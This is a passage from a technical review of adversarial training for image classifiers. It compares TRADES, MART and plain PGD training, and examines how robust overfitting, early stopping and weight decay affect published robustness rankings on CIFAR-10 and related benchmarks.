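The remaining results are mixed. On MNIST, TRADES and the Mądry method had almost the same accuracy under a 40-step attack, at 96.07% and 96.01%. When Zhang and colleagues attacked each CIFAR-10 model with images computed on the other, TRADES kept 70.14% accuracy and the Mądry model 66.00%. A TRADES-based entry also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 submissions, with a mean distance to the nearest successful attack 11.41% greater than the runner-up's. The win shows that the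 method was competitive under attacks chosen by others, but not how much the loss contributed, because rival teams were free to vary everything else too.

### What the MART paper reported

Wang and colleagues ran two sets of CIFAR-10 experiments with noticeably different training settings. The table sets them beside those of TRADES.

| Setting | TRADES, main comparison | MART, ablations | MART, main comparison |
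|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.031 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Training attack | 10 steps of 0.007 | 10 steps of 2/255 | 10 steps of 2/255 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Weight decay | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Weight of the KL term | 1 or 6 | 6 | 5 |

The TRADES weight decay is the default given in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023). The TRADES paper specifies 100 epochs with batches of 128 images, but its released code runs fewer epochs. Both MART setups divide the learning rate by ten at epochs 75 and 90.

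The weight decay of 3.5 × 10⁻³ is seven times the highest value that Pang and colleagues listed. Later papers don't treat it as part of MART. *A Spectral Perspective*, for example, lists 2 × 10⁻⁴ as the MART default. Weight decay matters, since Pang and colleagues later raised the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES by about 4 points by changing it from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴.

In this set-up, MART reached 55.57% accuracy under PGD-20, against 50.25% for TRADES and 47.55% for plain PGD training. Clean accuracy was 83.07% for MART, 82.90% for TRADES and 84.44% for plain PGD training. Compared with plain PGD training, MART was 8.0 points more accurate under attack and 1.4 points less accurate on clean images.

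Wang and colleagues say they set the baselines' hyperparameters "as per their original papers". The examples they list are specific to each method, such as the maximum margin for MMA, so it is unclear whether the baselines also had the unusual weight decay. If they did, Wang and colleagues may have tuned it only for MART; otherwise, the comparison changed the weight decay along with the loss. They used a weight of 4 for TRADES, whereas Zhang and colleagues had used 1 or 6 in their own comparisons.

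The WRN-34-10 experiment is more informative because it includes two checkpoints for each method, the last one and the one with the highest robust accuracy under the given attack. The table below gives results for PGD-20 and for the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which targets the difference between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes.

| Loss | Clean | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | C&W, best | C&W, last |
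|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 87.30 | 52.68 | 49.31 | 50.73 | 48.47 |
| TRADES | 84.22 | 56.40 | 53.16 | 51.98 | 51.12 |
| MART | 84.17 | 58.56 | 57.39 | 54.58 | 54.53 |

MART leads in every robust column, but by varying amounts. Under PGD-20, it beats plain PGD training by 8.1 points at the last checkpoint and 5.9 at the best. Under C&W at the best checkpoint, its lead is 3.9 points, and TRADES's lead over plain PGD training shrinks to 1.3. Comparing last checkpoints favours MART because it loses only 1.2 points between its best and last checkpoints under PGD-20, while plain PGD training and TRADES each lose more than three.

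Wang and colleagues offered three pieces of evidence that MART does not merely mask gradients. They reported that stronger attacks lowered its accuracy more than weak ones, that attacks with full access to the network did better than attacks transferred from another network, and that SPSA, an attack that uses no gradients, did not beat PGD. These checks are reasonable, but they predate AutoAttack.

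With 500,000 unlabelled images and a WRN-28-10, MART reached 65.04% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 63.10% for RST, which applies the TRADES loss to the same kind of data. RST had the higher clean accuracy, 89.70% against 86.30%, so here MART gained about two points of robustness over RST but lost 3.4 points of clean accuracy.

In the WRN-34-10 table, the baseline results matter as much as MART's. TRADES scores 56.40%, close to its published 56.61%, but plain PGD training scores 52.68% at its best checkpoint, 5.6 points above the figure Zhang and colleagues used for comparison. TRADES's lead over plain PGD training falls from 9.6 points to 3.7, almost entirely because the baseline is stronger.

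## The case that early stopping is enough

In the MART paper, the plain PGD baseline scored 5.6 points above the figure used in the TRADES paper. About 3.4 of those points came from testing its best checkpoint instead of its last. Rice and colleagues studied this effect in 2020, training more than 75 networks, and concluded that plain PGD training, stopped at the right epoch, matches almost every later method, including TRADES.

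### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues on a WRN-28-10. They kept the original 200-epoch schedule and tracked robust error under PGD-10 at 8/255. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate drop, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

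Clean error fell from 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint to 13.4% at the end, so anyone choosing by clean accuracy would have picked the later, less robust network. In ordinary training, test performance tends to improve until the end, so keeping the last checkpoint usually does no harm.

The effect also appeared on three other datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

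| Dataset | Radius | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figure is the least certain. Rice and colleagues continued training a released network rather than training one from scratch, and its robust error varied by about 9 points over the last five epochs. Its clean error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%, so the decline was not limited to robustness. When they limited the straight-line (ℓ₂) size of the change to each image instead of the largest change to any pixel, robust error rose less, by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 points on SVHN.

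Robust test error on CIFAR-10 began to rise right after the learning-rate drop, so Rice and colleagues tried smoother schedules, including linear, cosine and cyclic ones. All of them still led to robust overfitting, and their best checkpoints were worse than the stepwise schedule's. Doubling the width of the WRN-28-10 didn't prevent robust overfitting either. It lowered the best robust error to 41.8%, but the error rose to 48.8% by the end of training.

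### Early-stopped PGD training against TRADES

The TRADES paper reports 56.61% robust accuracy, or a robust error of 43.4%. Under the same PGD-20 test, Rice and colleagues' best plain PGD checkpoint had a robust error of 42.3%, 1.1 points lower. When they trained a network with the public TRADES code on the longer schedule of Mądry and colleagues, its robust error was 44.1% at its best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end of training.

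Their own attack, which takes ten steps of 2/255, was slightly stronger than the TRADES test, which takes 20 smaller steps. It raised the best-checkpoint errors to 43.2% for plain PGD training and 45.0% for TRADES.

| Robust error | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 45.0% | 50.6% |

(The paper sets TRADES's final 50.6% beside 44.1% in one place and 45.0% in another, so its rise was between 5.6 and 6.5 points.)

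Plain PGD training leads TRADES by 1.8 points when both are at their best checkpoint, while TRADES leads by 0.8 points when both are at the end of training. But if TRADES is at its best checkpoint and plain PGD training is at its last, TRADES appears to lead by 6.4 points.

The original TRADES comparison was close to this third case, because the TRADES code stops one epoch after its first learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues ran it for the full 100 epochs, the best checkpoint came just after that cut. The baseline of Mądry and colleagues had run its whole schedule without early stopping, so the TRADES paper compared a network near its peak with one well past its peak.

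A difference of 6.4 points is about two thirds of the published lead of 9.6. Early stopping can't explain the rest by itself. Pang and colleagues point out that Rice and colleagues' plain PGD network was more robust than the original even without early stopping, so something else in their training settings must also have helped.

### The validation check and other remedies

Rice and colleagues chose these best checkpoints using the test set, which can make results look better than they are. To measure this bias, they held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint for a ResNet-18. That checkpoint had 46.9% robust error on the test set, against 46.7% for the checkpoint chosen on the test set. The bias was therefore only 0.2 points, much less than the rise in error that early stopping avoids. They checked only plain PGD training on one small network, so the bias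 may not be as small for TRADES.

They also tested whether other remedies for overfitting could replace early stopping. ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ regularisation penalise large weights. Cutout masks part of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images. The semi-supervised method adds data from outside CIFAR-10. The table gives robust error on the ResNet-18, with each remedy at its best setting.

| Remedy | Best checkpoint | End of training |
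|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with validation images | 46.7% | 46.9% (chosen checkpoint) |
| ℓ₁ regularisation | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ₂ regularisation | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Semi-supervised training | 40.2% | 47.1% |

(An appendix to the paper gives 51.4% in place of 55.2% for ℓ₂ regularisation, which is still worse than early stopping.)

None of the remedies beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Combining them with early stopping lowered robust error by at most 0.4 points, except for semi-supervised training, which lowered it by 6.5 points. That method adds training images, so its success doesn't show that changing the loss would have the same effect. Its robust error also fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch, so the choice of checkpoint mattered even without a steady decline in robustness.

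### How well matched the comparison was

Rice and colleagues tested plain PGD training and TRADES with the same attack and, they say, the same architecture. They call it a WRN-28-10, but the TRADES paper names the deeper WRN-34-10. If the depths did differ, plain PGD training had the smaller network, so depth is unlikely to explain its lead.

Pang and colleagues list three settings that differed between plain PGD training and TRADES: the weight decay, the batch-normalisation mode and the starting point of the training attack. Plain PGD training used a higher weight decay, 5 × 10⁻⁴ against 2 × 10⁻⁴ for TRADES, and its attack started anywhere within the radius instead of very close to the image. They found that switching between the two sets of settings could change robust accuracy by about 5 points, with weight decay as an important cause. Plain PGD training led by only 1.1 to 1.8 points,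 so these settings could easily have decided which method came out ahead.

There is also no estimate of how much the results vary between training runs. The ranges Rice and colleagues report for final errors cover the last five epochs of training, not repeated runs from different random starts.

They also tested only with PGD, which was another limitation. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on networks from both papers. The plain PGD network had 53.42% robust accuracy and the TRADES network 53.08%, a difference of 0.34 points. Under AutoAttack's cross-entropy component alone, the figures were 57.00% and 55.28%, so adding the other attacks removed most of the plain PGD network's lead.

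That tie may understate how well TRADES performs. Croce and Hein list a published robust accuracy of 58% for the plain PGD network. This matches Rice and colleagues' double-width network, which had a best robust error of 41.8% (58.2% accuracy), more closely than their standard one. If Croce and Hein tested the double-width network, TRADES achieved nearly the same AutoAttack accuracy with half the width. The test radii also differed slightly, at 8/255 for plain PGD training and 0.031 for TRADES.

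Rice and colleagues showed that a network can reach the PGD-20 accuracy published for TRADES without the TRADES loss, so the original 9.6-point lead does not measure what that loss contributes. The loss may still help, because TRADES was not trained with the weight decay that plain PGD training had. Gowal and colleagues trained both methods in one pipeline and found TRADES about a point ahead at equal training radii.

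### Overfitting and the losses in newer work

Comparing the losses at both checkpoints shows how much of a loss's lead over plain PGD training comes from overfitting. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) makes this comparison for a ResNet-18, with the same schedule and weight decay for every loss. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest PGD-20 accuracy. The table gives each lead in percentage points of AutoAttack accuracy.

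| Dataset | TRADES, best | TRADES, last | MART, best | MART, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.71 | 5.44 | 1.12 | 2.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.06 | 3.15 | 0.28 | 2.80 |
| SVHN | 3.57 | 6.21 | 3.96 | 5.09 |

Plain PGD training loses more robustness late in training, so every lead over it is larger at the last checkpoint than with early stopping. For TRADES, this extra loss accounts for about 69% of the final lead on CIFAR-10, 98% on CIFAR-100 and 43% on SVHN. Early stopping therefore removes almost all of the lead on CIFAR-100 but less than half of it on SVHN. The weight decay was 3.5 × 10⁻³, the unusually high value from the MART paper, and tuning each method separately might change these shares.

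The same results cast doubt on MART's resistance to overfitting. Its PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 5.07 points between the best and last checkpoints, more than the 4.43-point drop for plain PGD training. In the MART paper, the drop for MART was 1.2 points on a larger network.

A method can prevent overfitting almost entirely and still be no better than plain PGD training with early stopping. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trains on images from BETA, an attack that maximises the gap between the highest wrong-class score and the true class's score. On a ResNet-18 under PGD-10, its accuracy fell only from 45.67% at the best checkpoint to 45.39% at the last, while that of plain PGD training fell from 46.74% to 39.90%. BETA training is therefore 5.5 points more accurate at the last checkpoint, but 1.1 points less accurate when each method is stopped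 at its best.

The cause of robust overfitting may explain why TRADES suffers less from it. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. Under plain PGD training, the network began to fit the hardest 10,000 images under attack after the learning-rate drop, just as robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the easiest 10,000 did not change. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network was memorising the labels of the hard images.

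They then softened the training labels, lowering the target probability of the true class most for the hardest images. On a WRN-28-10, this raised accuracy under A³, a strong adaptive attack, from 51.80% to 54.03% for plain PGD training and from 54.08% to 55.19% for TRADES. TRADES's lead shrank from 2.28 points to 1.16, as one would expect if TRADES already limits some of the memorisation that the softer labels prevent.

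Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, looked for training images that networks fail to learn robustly even at their peak. They trained 60 networks for each of several architectures, using six methods with ten random seeds each. All 60 ResNet-18 networks misclassified the same 5,217 images. Plain PGD training alone left 8,360 images unlearned and TRADES left 10,217, so TRADES seems to fit the hardest images less closely. The pattern was the same for the two Wide ResNets but reversed for a smaller MobileNet-V2.

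Lee and Chung mainly study distillation, in which a "student" network learns to copy the probabilities of an already robust "teacher". They found that a teacher's confidence on the unlearnable images caused the student to memorise noise, while an uncertain teacher reduced overfitting. In TRADES, the network's own prediction on the clean image acts much like the teacher's. That prediction is often uncertain on hard images, which may be why TRADES overfits less than plain PGD training, whose target is always the full label.

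TRADES may also have an advantage unrelated to overfitting. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared it with plain PGD training for fine-tuning pre-trained networks. TRADES did better on average, particularly on larger networks, but the two methods were about equal on attention-based networks.

Overfitting is unlikely to explain all of TRADES's lead over plain PGD training, because the lead persists at smaller radii. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is much milder at 2/255 than at 8/255, so if overfitting were the only cause, the lead should nearly vanish at 2/255. In Lee and colleagues' results without softened labels, it fell from 2.28 points at 8/255 to 1.54 at 4/255 and 1.25 at 2/255. Plain PGD training also makes far fewer errors at 2/255, so the lead grew as a share of those errors, from 4.7%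 at 8/255 to 7.4% at 2/255.

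## The case that training settings decide the ranking

In Rice and colleagues' experiments, plain PGD training with early stopping caught up with TRADES. TRADES had also stopped early, so early stopping alone cannot explain the result. Pang and colleagues investigated this puzzle and traced it mainly to weight decay, which was lower for TRADES.

In slides for the paper, Pang and colleagues list three studies with conflicting results on which method is more robust, along with the weight decay each used.

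| Study | Weight decay, TRADES | Weight decay, plain PGD | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The TRADES paper | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | TRADES |
| Rice and colleagues | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Plain PGD |
| Gowal and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | TRADES |

They conclude that nobody is wrong. Plain PGD training came out ahead only in the study that gave it a higher weight decay than TRADES. The difference in weight decay explains which method ranked first, but not the size of TRADES's lead, which was far larger in the original TRADES paper than in Gowal and colleagues' study, largely because the original paper's baseline was weak.

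### The settings of 21 papers

Pang and colleagues then collected the CIFAR-10 training settings of 21 adversarial training methods, some from the papers and some from the released code.

| Setting | Values across the 21 papers |
|---|---|
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 in 14 papers, from 0.01 to 0.3 in the rest |
| Length of training | 30 to 300 epochs |
| Batch size | 128 images in 11 papers, from 32 to 256 in the rest |
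| Weight decay | 1 × 10⁻⁴ in 4 papers, 2 × 10⁻⁴ in 9, 5 × 10⁻⁴ in 8 |
| Early stopping of training | 2 papers (TRADES and Rice and colleagues) |
| Gradual warm-up | of the learning rate in 2 papers, of the radius in 2 others |

They suggest that 2 × 10⁻⁴ spread from Mądry and colleagues' work, while 5 × 10⁻⁴ is common in deep learning generally. They add that researchers usually compare methods on the same network but pay much less attention to settings like these.

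Robust overfitting tends to set in after the first learning-rate cut. Among the 18 methods with a stepwise schedule, training continued after that cut for between 1 epoch (TRADES) and 150 epochs. Most of these methods did not stop early, so some had far more time to overfit than others.

MART is not among the 21 methods, and Pang and colleagues did not retrain it. Their experiments compare plain PGD training with TRADES and provide no direct evidence about MART's lead.

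### Weight decay and robust accuracy

Pang and colleagues trained plain PGD networks that differed only in weight decay. Each run lasted 110 epochs with batches of 128 images. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 105. They reported each network's checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy, so every network benefited from early stopping.

| Network | Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
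|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| WRN-34-10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| WRN-34-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| WRN-34-20 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.21 | 49.74 | 47.58 |
| WRN-34-20 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.73 | 51.39 | 49.03 |
| WRN-34-20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.97 | 57.57 | 53.26 |

On the WRN-34-10, raising the weight decay from the lowest value to the highest added 5.8 points of AutoAttack accuracy and 7.2 points of PGD-10 accuracy. Doubling the network's width, which takes far more compute, added only about 1.1 points of AutoAttack accuracy at either weight decay.

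Clean accuracy barely reflected this difference. It varied by less than 0.3 points on the WRN-34-10 and was highest at 2 × 10⁻⁴, so anyone who tuned weight decay on clean accuracy would have chosen that value and lost 3.5 points of robustness. When Pang and colleagues trained the same network on unaltered images only, the three values again gave similar clean accuracy. Habits from ordinary training, where the choice among these values matters little, are therefore a poor guide to adversarial training.

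Rice and colleagues had also varied weight decay and found that it added little to early stopping. But according to Pang and colleagues, the lowest value Rice's group tried was 5 × 10⁻⁴, the best of the three common values, and the others were 10 to 10,000 times larger. The search therefore missed the lower values that 13 of the 21 papers used.

### Overfitting and margins as explanations

Pang and colleagues' main explanation is overfitting. With a lower weight decay, the WRN-34-10 learned faster at first, but its robust accuracy peaked and began to fall sooner, well before the learning-rate cut at epoch 100. Choosing the best checkpoint doesn't fully correct for this, because robust accuracy usually jumps just after a cut, and the network had already begun to overfit by then.

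The fixed schedule might therefore have put the lower values at a disadvantage. To check, Pang and colleagues retrained the networks at 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ with the cuts at epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting began. These networks matched the clean accuracy of the one trained at 5 × 10⁻⁴ but were still less robust, so the late cuts explain at most part of the gap. The paper reports this check only as training curves, without final figures, so it is unclear how much of the gap the earlier cuts closed.

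The paper also links higher weight decay to larger margins, the distances between images and the decision boundary. Pang and colleagues moved a few test images by varying amounts along both a PGD-10 perturbation and a random direction, and plotted where the network still classified them correctly. The correct regions were larger with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. This fits the accuracy figures but does little to explain them, because robust accuracy at a given radius is the share of images whose margin exceeds that radius.

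Results from two faster methods are consistent with the overfitting account. FastAT trains on one-step attacks, and FreeAT uses each gradient computation for both the attack and the weight update. Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 for 15 epochs with FastAT and for 24 with FreeAT. Raising the weight decay from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ improved AutoAttack accuracy by 1.1 points for FastAT and 1.4 for FreeAT, compared with 3.5 for plain PGD training over 110 epochs. Shorter training leaves less time to overfit, which could explain the smaller gains, but the two methods also used different attacks and learning-rate schedules.

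### The other settings

The remaining settings mostly had much smaller effects. The table gives the change in AutoAttack accuracy for plain PGD training on a WRN-34-10, starting from 52.19% at a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

| Change to the training settings | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 48.72 | −3.47 |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 53.00 | +0.81 |
| Softplus activation in place of ReLU | 52.70 | +0.51 |
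| Batch normalisation in eval mode during the attack | 51.93 | −0.26 |
| Learning-rate warm-up over 15 epochs | 52.13 | −0.06 |
| Adam optimiser in place of SGD with momentum | 46.52 | −5.67 |

Adam did badly, but Pang and colleagues tried it at only one learning rate, and most adversarial training methods use SGD. The three other versions of SGD they tested came within 0.6 points of the standard one.

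Label smoothing sets the target probability of the true class slightly below 1 and shares the rest among the other classes. Because it can mask gradients, Pang and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 networks trained with label smoothing against 1,000-step PGD with ten restarts. Smoothing still helped, but by only about 0.4 points when the attack targeted the margin between the true class and the strongest wrong one.

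Batch normalisation mode, which also differed between the TRADES code and that of Rice and colleagues, had little effect on robustness. Across six architectures, switching from train to eval mode changed AutoAttack accuracy by between −0.34 and +0.24 points and raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points. Pang and colleagues also prefer eval mode because, in train mode, the layers record the mean and variance of every intermediate image in the attack, which distorts the running averages that the network uses at test time.

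Softplus, a smooth version of the usual ReLU activation, helped small networks more than large ones. For TRADES at a radius of 8/255, it added about 1.4 points of AutoAttack accuracy on a ResNet-18 but changed the result by less than 0.2 points on the Wide ResNets. The gains from different settings were also not additive. On a WRN-34-10 trained with plain PGD, softplus with label smoothing of 0.1 reached 53.01%, no better than label smoothing of 0.2 alone.

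Batch size is unimportant only if the learning rate changes with it. In the notes to their code, Pang and colleagues rate batch size as insignificant and early stopping and weight decay as "critical". But when they kept the learning rate at 0.1 and increased the batch from 128 to 512 images, the PGD-10 accuracy of the WRN-34-10 fell from 56.60% to 50.17%, nearly as large a drop as the one from the lowest weight decay. Increasing the learning rate in proportion to the batch size brought accuracy back up to 55.49%. Five of the 21 papers used batches of 256, and four of those kept the learning rate at 0.1, a combination that lowered accuracy by 3.7 points in the same experiment.

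### Both losses at both weight decays

Pang and colleagues also retrained TRADES at two values of weight decay. Together with the results above, these runs give a two-by-two comparison that shows the effect of changing the loss or the weight decay alone. The figures below are AutoAttack accuracies for a WRN-34-10 at a radius of 8/255, with batch normalisation in train mode.

| Loss | Weight decay 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
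|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 48.72 | 52.19 |
| TRADES | 50.94 | 53.83 |

TRADES beats plain PGD training by 2.2 points when both use the lower weight decay and by 1.6 points when both use the higher. But TRADES at the lower weight decay is 1.3 points behind plain PGD training at the higher, while TRADES at the higher is 5.1 points ahead of plain PGD training at the lower. A comparison that didn't match weight decay could therefore have found TRADES anywhere from slightly worse to much better.

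The combination in which TRADES falls behind is close to Rice and colleagues' experiment, where plain PGD training led by 1.8 points under a ten-step attack. With that experiment's weight decays and batch-normalisation modes, Pang and colleagues' plain PGD network reached 56.60% accuracy under PGD-10 and their TRADES network 54.58%. This 2.0-point lead disappears when TRADES uses the same weight decay as plain PGD training.

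The WRN-34-20 shows the same pattern. TRADES led by 2.2 points when both methods used 2 × 10⁻⁴ (51.18% against 49.03%) and by 1.0 when both used 5 × 10⁻⁴ (54.22% against 53.26%). TRADES at 2 × 10⁻⁴ again fell behind plain PGD training at 5 × 10⁻⁴, by 2.1 points. On a ResNet-18, with both methods at 5 × 10⁻⁴, TRADES led by only 0.45 points (48.96% against 48.51%).

Some of these leads are small enough that chance could matter. Pang and colleagues trained TRADES on a WRN-34-10 with five random seeds, and AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 points at a radius of 8/255 and 0.24 at 0.031. They did not repeat the plain PGD runs. If PGD runs vary as much as the TRADES runs at 0.031, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.34 points. The 1.6-point lead on the WRN-34-10 is nearly five times that and the 1.0-point lead on the WRN-34-20 nearly three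 times, so both are probably real. The ResNet-18 lead is little more than one standard deviation and could easily be noise.

Raising the weight decay improved the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES by 2.0 to 3.8 points in the six pairs of Wide ResNet runs that differ only in weight decay, and by 2.9 points in the two-by-two table. These gains are somewhat smaller than the roughly 4 points stated in the paper. The clean accuracy of the WRN-34-10 changed by less than half a point in either direction, so TRADES responds to weight decay much as plain PGD training does.

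### How well the two rows match

The two rows of the two-by-two table come from separate codebases. Pang and colleagues adapted their plain PGD code from Rice and colleagues and trained TRADES with code based on its original release. Both rows use the same dataset, radius, network and test attack. The schedule also appears to be the same, since Pang and colleagues state in their code notes that the retrained TRADES networks also ran for 110 epochs, with learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 105.

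Two other choices are less certain. The paper states that it keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy only for its default setting, plain PGD training. If the TRADES figures came from the last checkpoint, those networks had trained for ten epochs past the first cut and had probably lost some robustness, so the table would understate TRADES's lead. The paper also gives no value for the trade-off weight β. β was probably close to 6, because the network retrained with the original weight decay and batch-normalisation mode reached 85.17% clean accuracy, near the 84.92% that the TRADES paper reports for β = 6 and well below its figure for β = 1.

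A larger concern is that the shared schedule may not suit both weight decays. The TRADES network that Zhang and colleagues released has an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.08% at a radius of 0.031. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES at the same radius, weight decay and batch-normalisation mode, they got only 51.85%. Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate at epoch 75, whereas Pang and colleagues kept it high until epoch 100. Since a low weight decay brings earlier overfitting, the later cut may well explain the 1.2-point drop.

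In the table's most striking result, TRADES at a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ trails plain PGD training at 5 × 10⁻⁴ by 1.3 points. That deficit reflects the schedule as well as the weight decay. The released TRADES network, trained at the lower weight decay with its own schedule, is 0.9 points ahead of Pang and colleagues' plain PGD WRN-34-10, which reached 52.19% at the higher one. Part of that lead comes from the TRADES network's slightly smaller test radius, which was worth 0.3 to 0.6 points in the retrained networks at the lower weight decay. Without that advantage, the two are roughly level.

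The comparison at 5 × 10⁻⁴ is more reliable, because the 110-epoch schedule suits that value. TRADES leads there by 1.6 points on the WRN-34-10 and 1.0 on the WRN-34-20, close to the 1.1 points that Gowal and colleagues found in a single pipeline at equal training radii.

The paper also helps settle the widths of the two networks that nearly tied in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack results. Pang and colleagues list Rice and colleagues' plain PGD network as a WRN-34-20 and the released TRADES network as a WRN-34-10, so plain PGD training used a network twice as wide to get a similar result.

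### Gains that settings inflate or hide

Pang and colleagues warn that mismatched training settings can make a new method look better or worse than it is. It can look better if its developers choose good settings for it and compare it with a baseline that has poor ones. In the two-by-two table, TRADES would appear to gain 5.1 points if it were trained with the higher weight decay and plain PGD with the lower, although changing the loss alone adds only 1.6 to 2.2. Smaller settings, such as the activation function, can have the same effect. On a ResNet-18, adding softplus to TRADES gave about three times the gain of switching from plain PGD training to TRADES, so if a paper introduced a loss and a smooth activation together, it would be easy to credit the wrong one.

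A useful method can also look worthless if its released code has poor settings. Benchmarks of downloaded networks are prone to this error, and Pang and colleagues think it happened to TRADES.

In the AutoAttack ranking of the time for methods that used no extra training data, the retrained TRADES networks overtook methods designed to improve on the 2019 loss. At a radius of 8/255, the WRN-34-20 took first place with 54.39% robust accuracy and the WRN-34-10 averaged 53.94% over its five seeds, compared with 53.74% for the best earlier entry. At a radius of 0.031, the retrained WRN-34-10 averaged 54.28%, ahead of a newer method at 53.34% and the original TRADES network at 53.08%.

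According to the paper, the retrained WRN-34-10 differs from the original TRADES only in weight decay, but the code notes also list a longer training schedule. Together, the two changes improve on the released network at 0.031 by 1.2 points on average.

The new ranking also compares methods trained under different settings. Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with better settings but took the other entries from their published networks. The method from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, a close rival, had reached 53.51% on a WRN-34-10 with a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The retrained TRADES beat it by 0.4 points, but TRADES had gained far more than that from a higher weight decay. Pang and colleagues therefore encourage researchers to retrain older defences with well-tuned settings before ranking them.

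## The losses compared in one pipeline

Pang and colleagues found TRADES 1.6 points ahead of plain PGD training when both used the better weight decay, but the two methods ran in separate codebases. Gowal and colleagues trained plain PGD, TRADES and MART in a single pipeline. They found that TRADES led by about one point and concluded, contrary to Rice and colleagues, that TRADES with early stopping is the stronger method.

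### Three losses under one set of settings

Gowal and colleagues made this comparison as part of a larger study of more than 150 robust networks, in which they mostly varied one ingredient at a time. They trained each WRN-28-10 for 200 epochs in batches of 128 images, with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold halfway through training and again at three quarters. In a second series, they added 500,000 web images and drew half of each batch from these and half from CIFAR-10.

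During training they measured accuracy under PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images and kept the checkpoint with the best result. They trained every variant twice and tested the network that did better in validation.

The final test ran two versions of APGD, one on cross-entropy and one on the difference of logits ratio, with five restarts each. It then ran MultiTargeted, which aims at the wrong classes one by one. This test leaves out AutoAttack's FAB and Square Attack, but the results are nearly the same. Rice and colleagues' released network scored 53.38% on this test and 53.42% on the full AutoAttack.

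| Loss | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Robust accuracy, 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| TRADES | 51.91 | 59.45 |
| MART | 51.93 | 58.25 |

TRADES beats plain PGD training by 1.11 points without extra data and 1.04 with it. MART matches TRADES without extra data but does slightly worse than plain PGD training when extra data is used. Checkpoints were chosen using PGD-40, a fairly weak attack, and this may have hurt MART, because its networks tend to look stronger under weak attacks than they are.

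The shared settings probably favoured plain PGD training, because Gowal and colleagues checked them on that method and did not repeat the checks for TRADES or MART. With PGD, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ was the best they tried, 200 epochs beat 50, 100 and 400, and the stepwise schedule beat two smoother ones by more than three points. They note that the best schedule may depend on the training method.

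Even so, three changes each improved plain PGD training. It reached 51.68% with larger batches of 512 images and a learning rate raised to suit, 51.49% with a fifth of the training images turned grey, and 51.31% with 16 attack steps instead of 10. Each change closes between about half and four fifths of the gap to TRADES, though TRADES might benefit from them too.

Changing the training radius did help both methods. Plain PGD training rose to 51.81%, while TRADES reached 52.80% with a training radius of 8.8/255, according to an appendix to the paper. With the best radius tried for each, TRADES still leads by about one percentage point.

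### Which part of TRADES helps

TRADES differs from plain PGD training in two ways: its attack maximises KL divergence instead of cross-entropy, and its weight update minimises a clean loss plus a consistency term. Gowal and colleagues tested these changes separately by combining each training loss with three attacks. The attacks maximise cross-entropy, KL divergence or the margin, which is the gap between the highest wrong-class score and the true class's score.

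| The attack maximises | Plain loss | TRADES loss | Plain loss, extra data | TRADES loss, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 50.80 | 52.76 | 58.41 | 58.98 |
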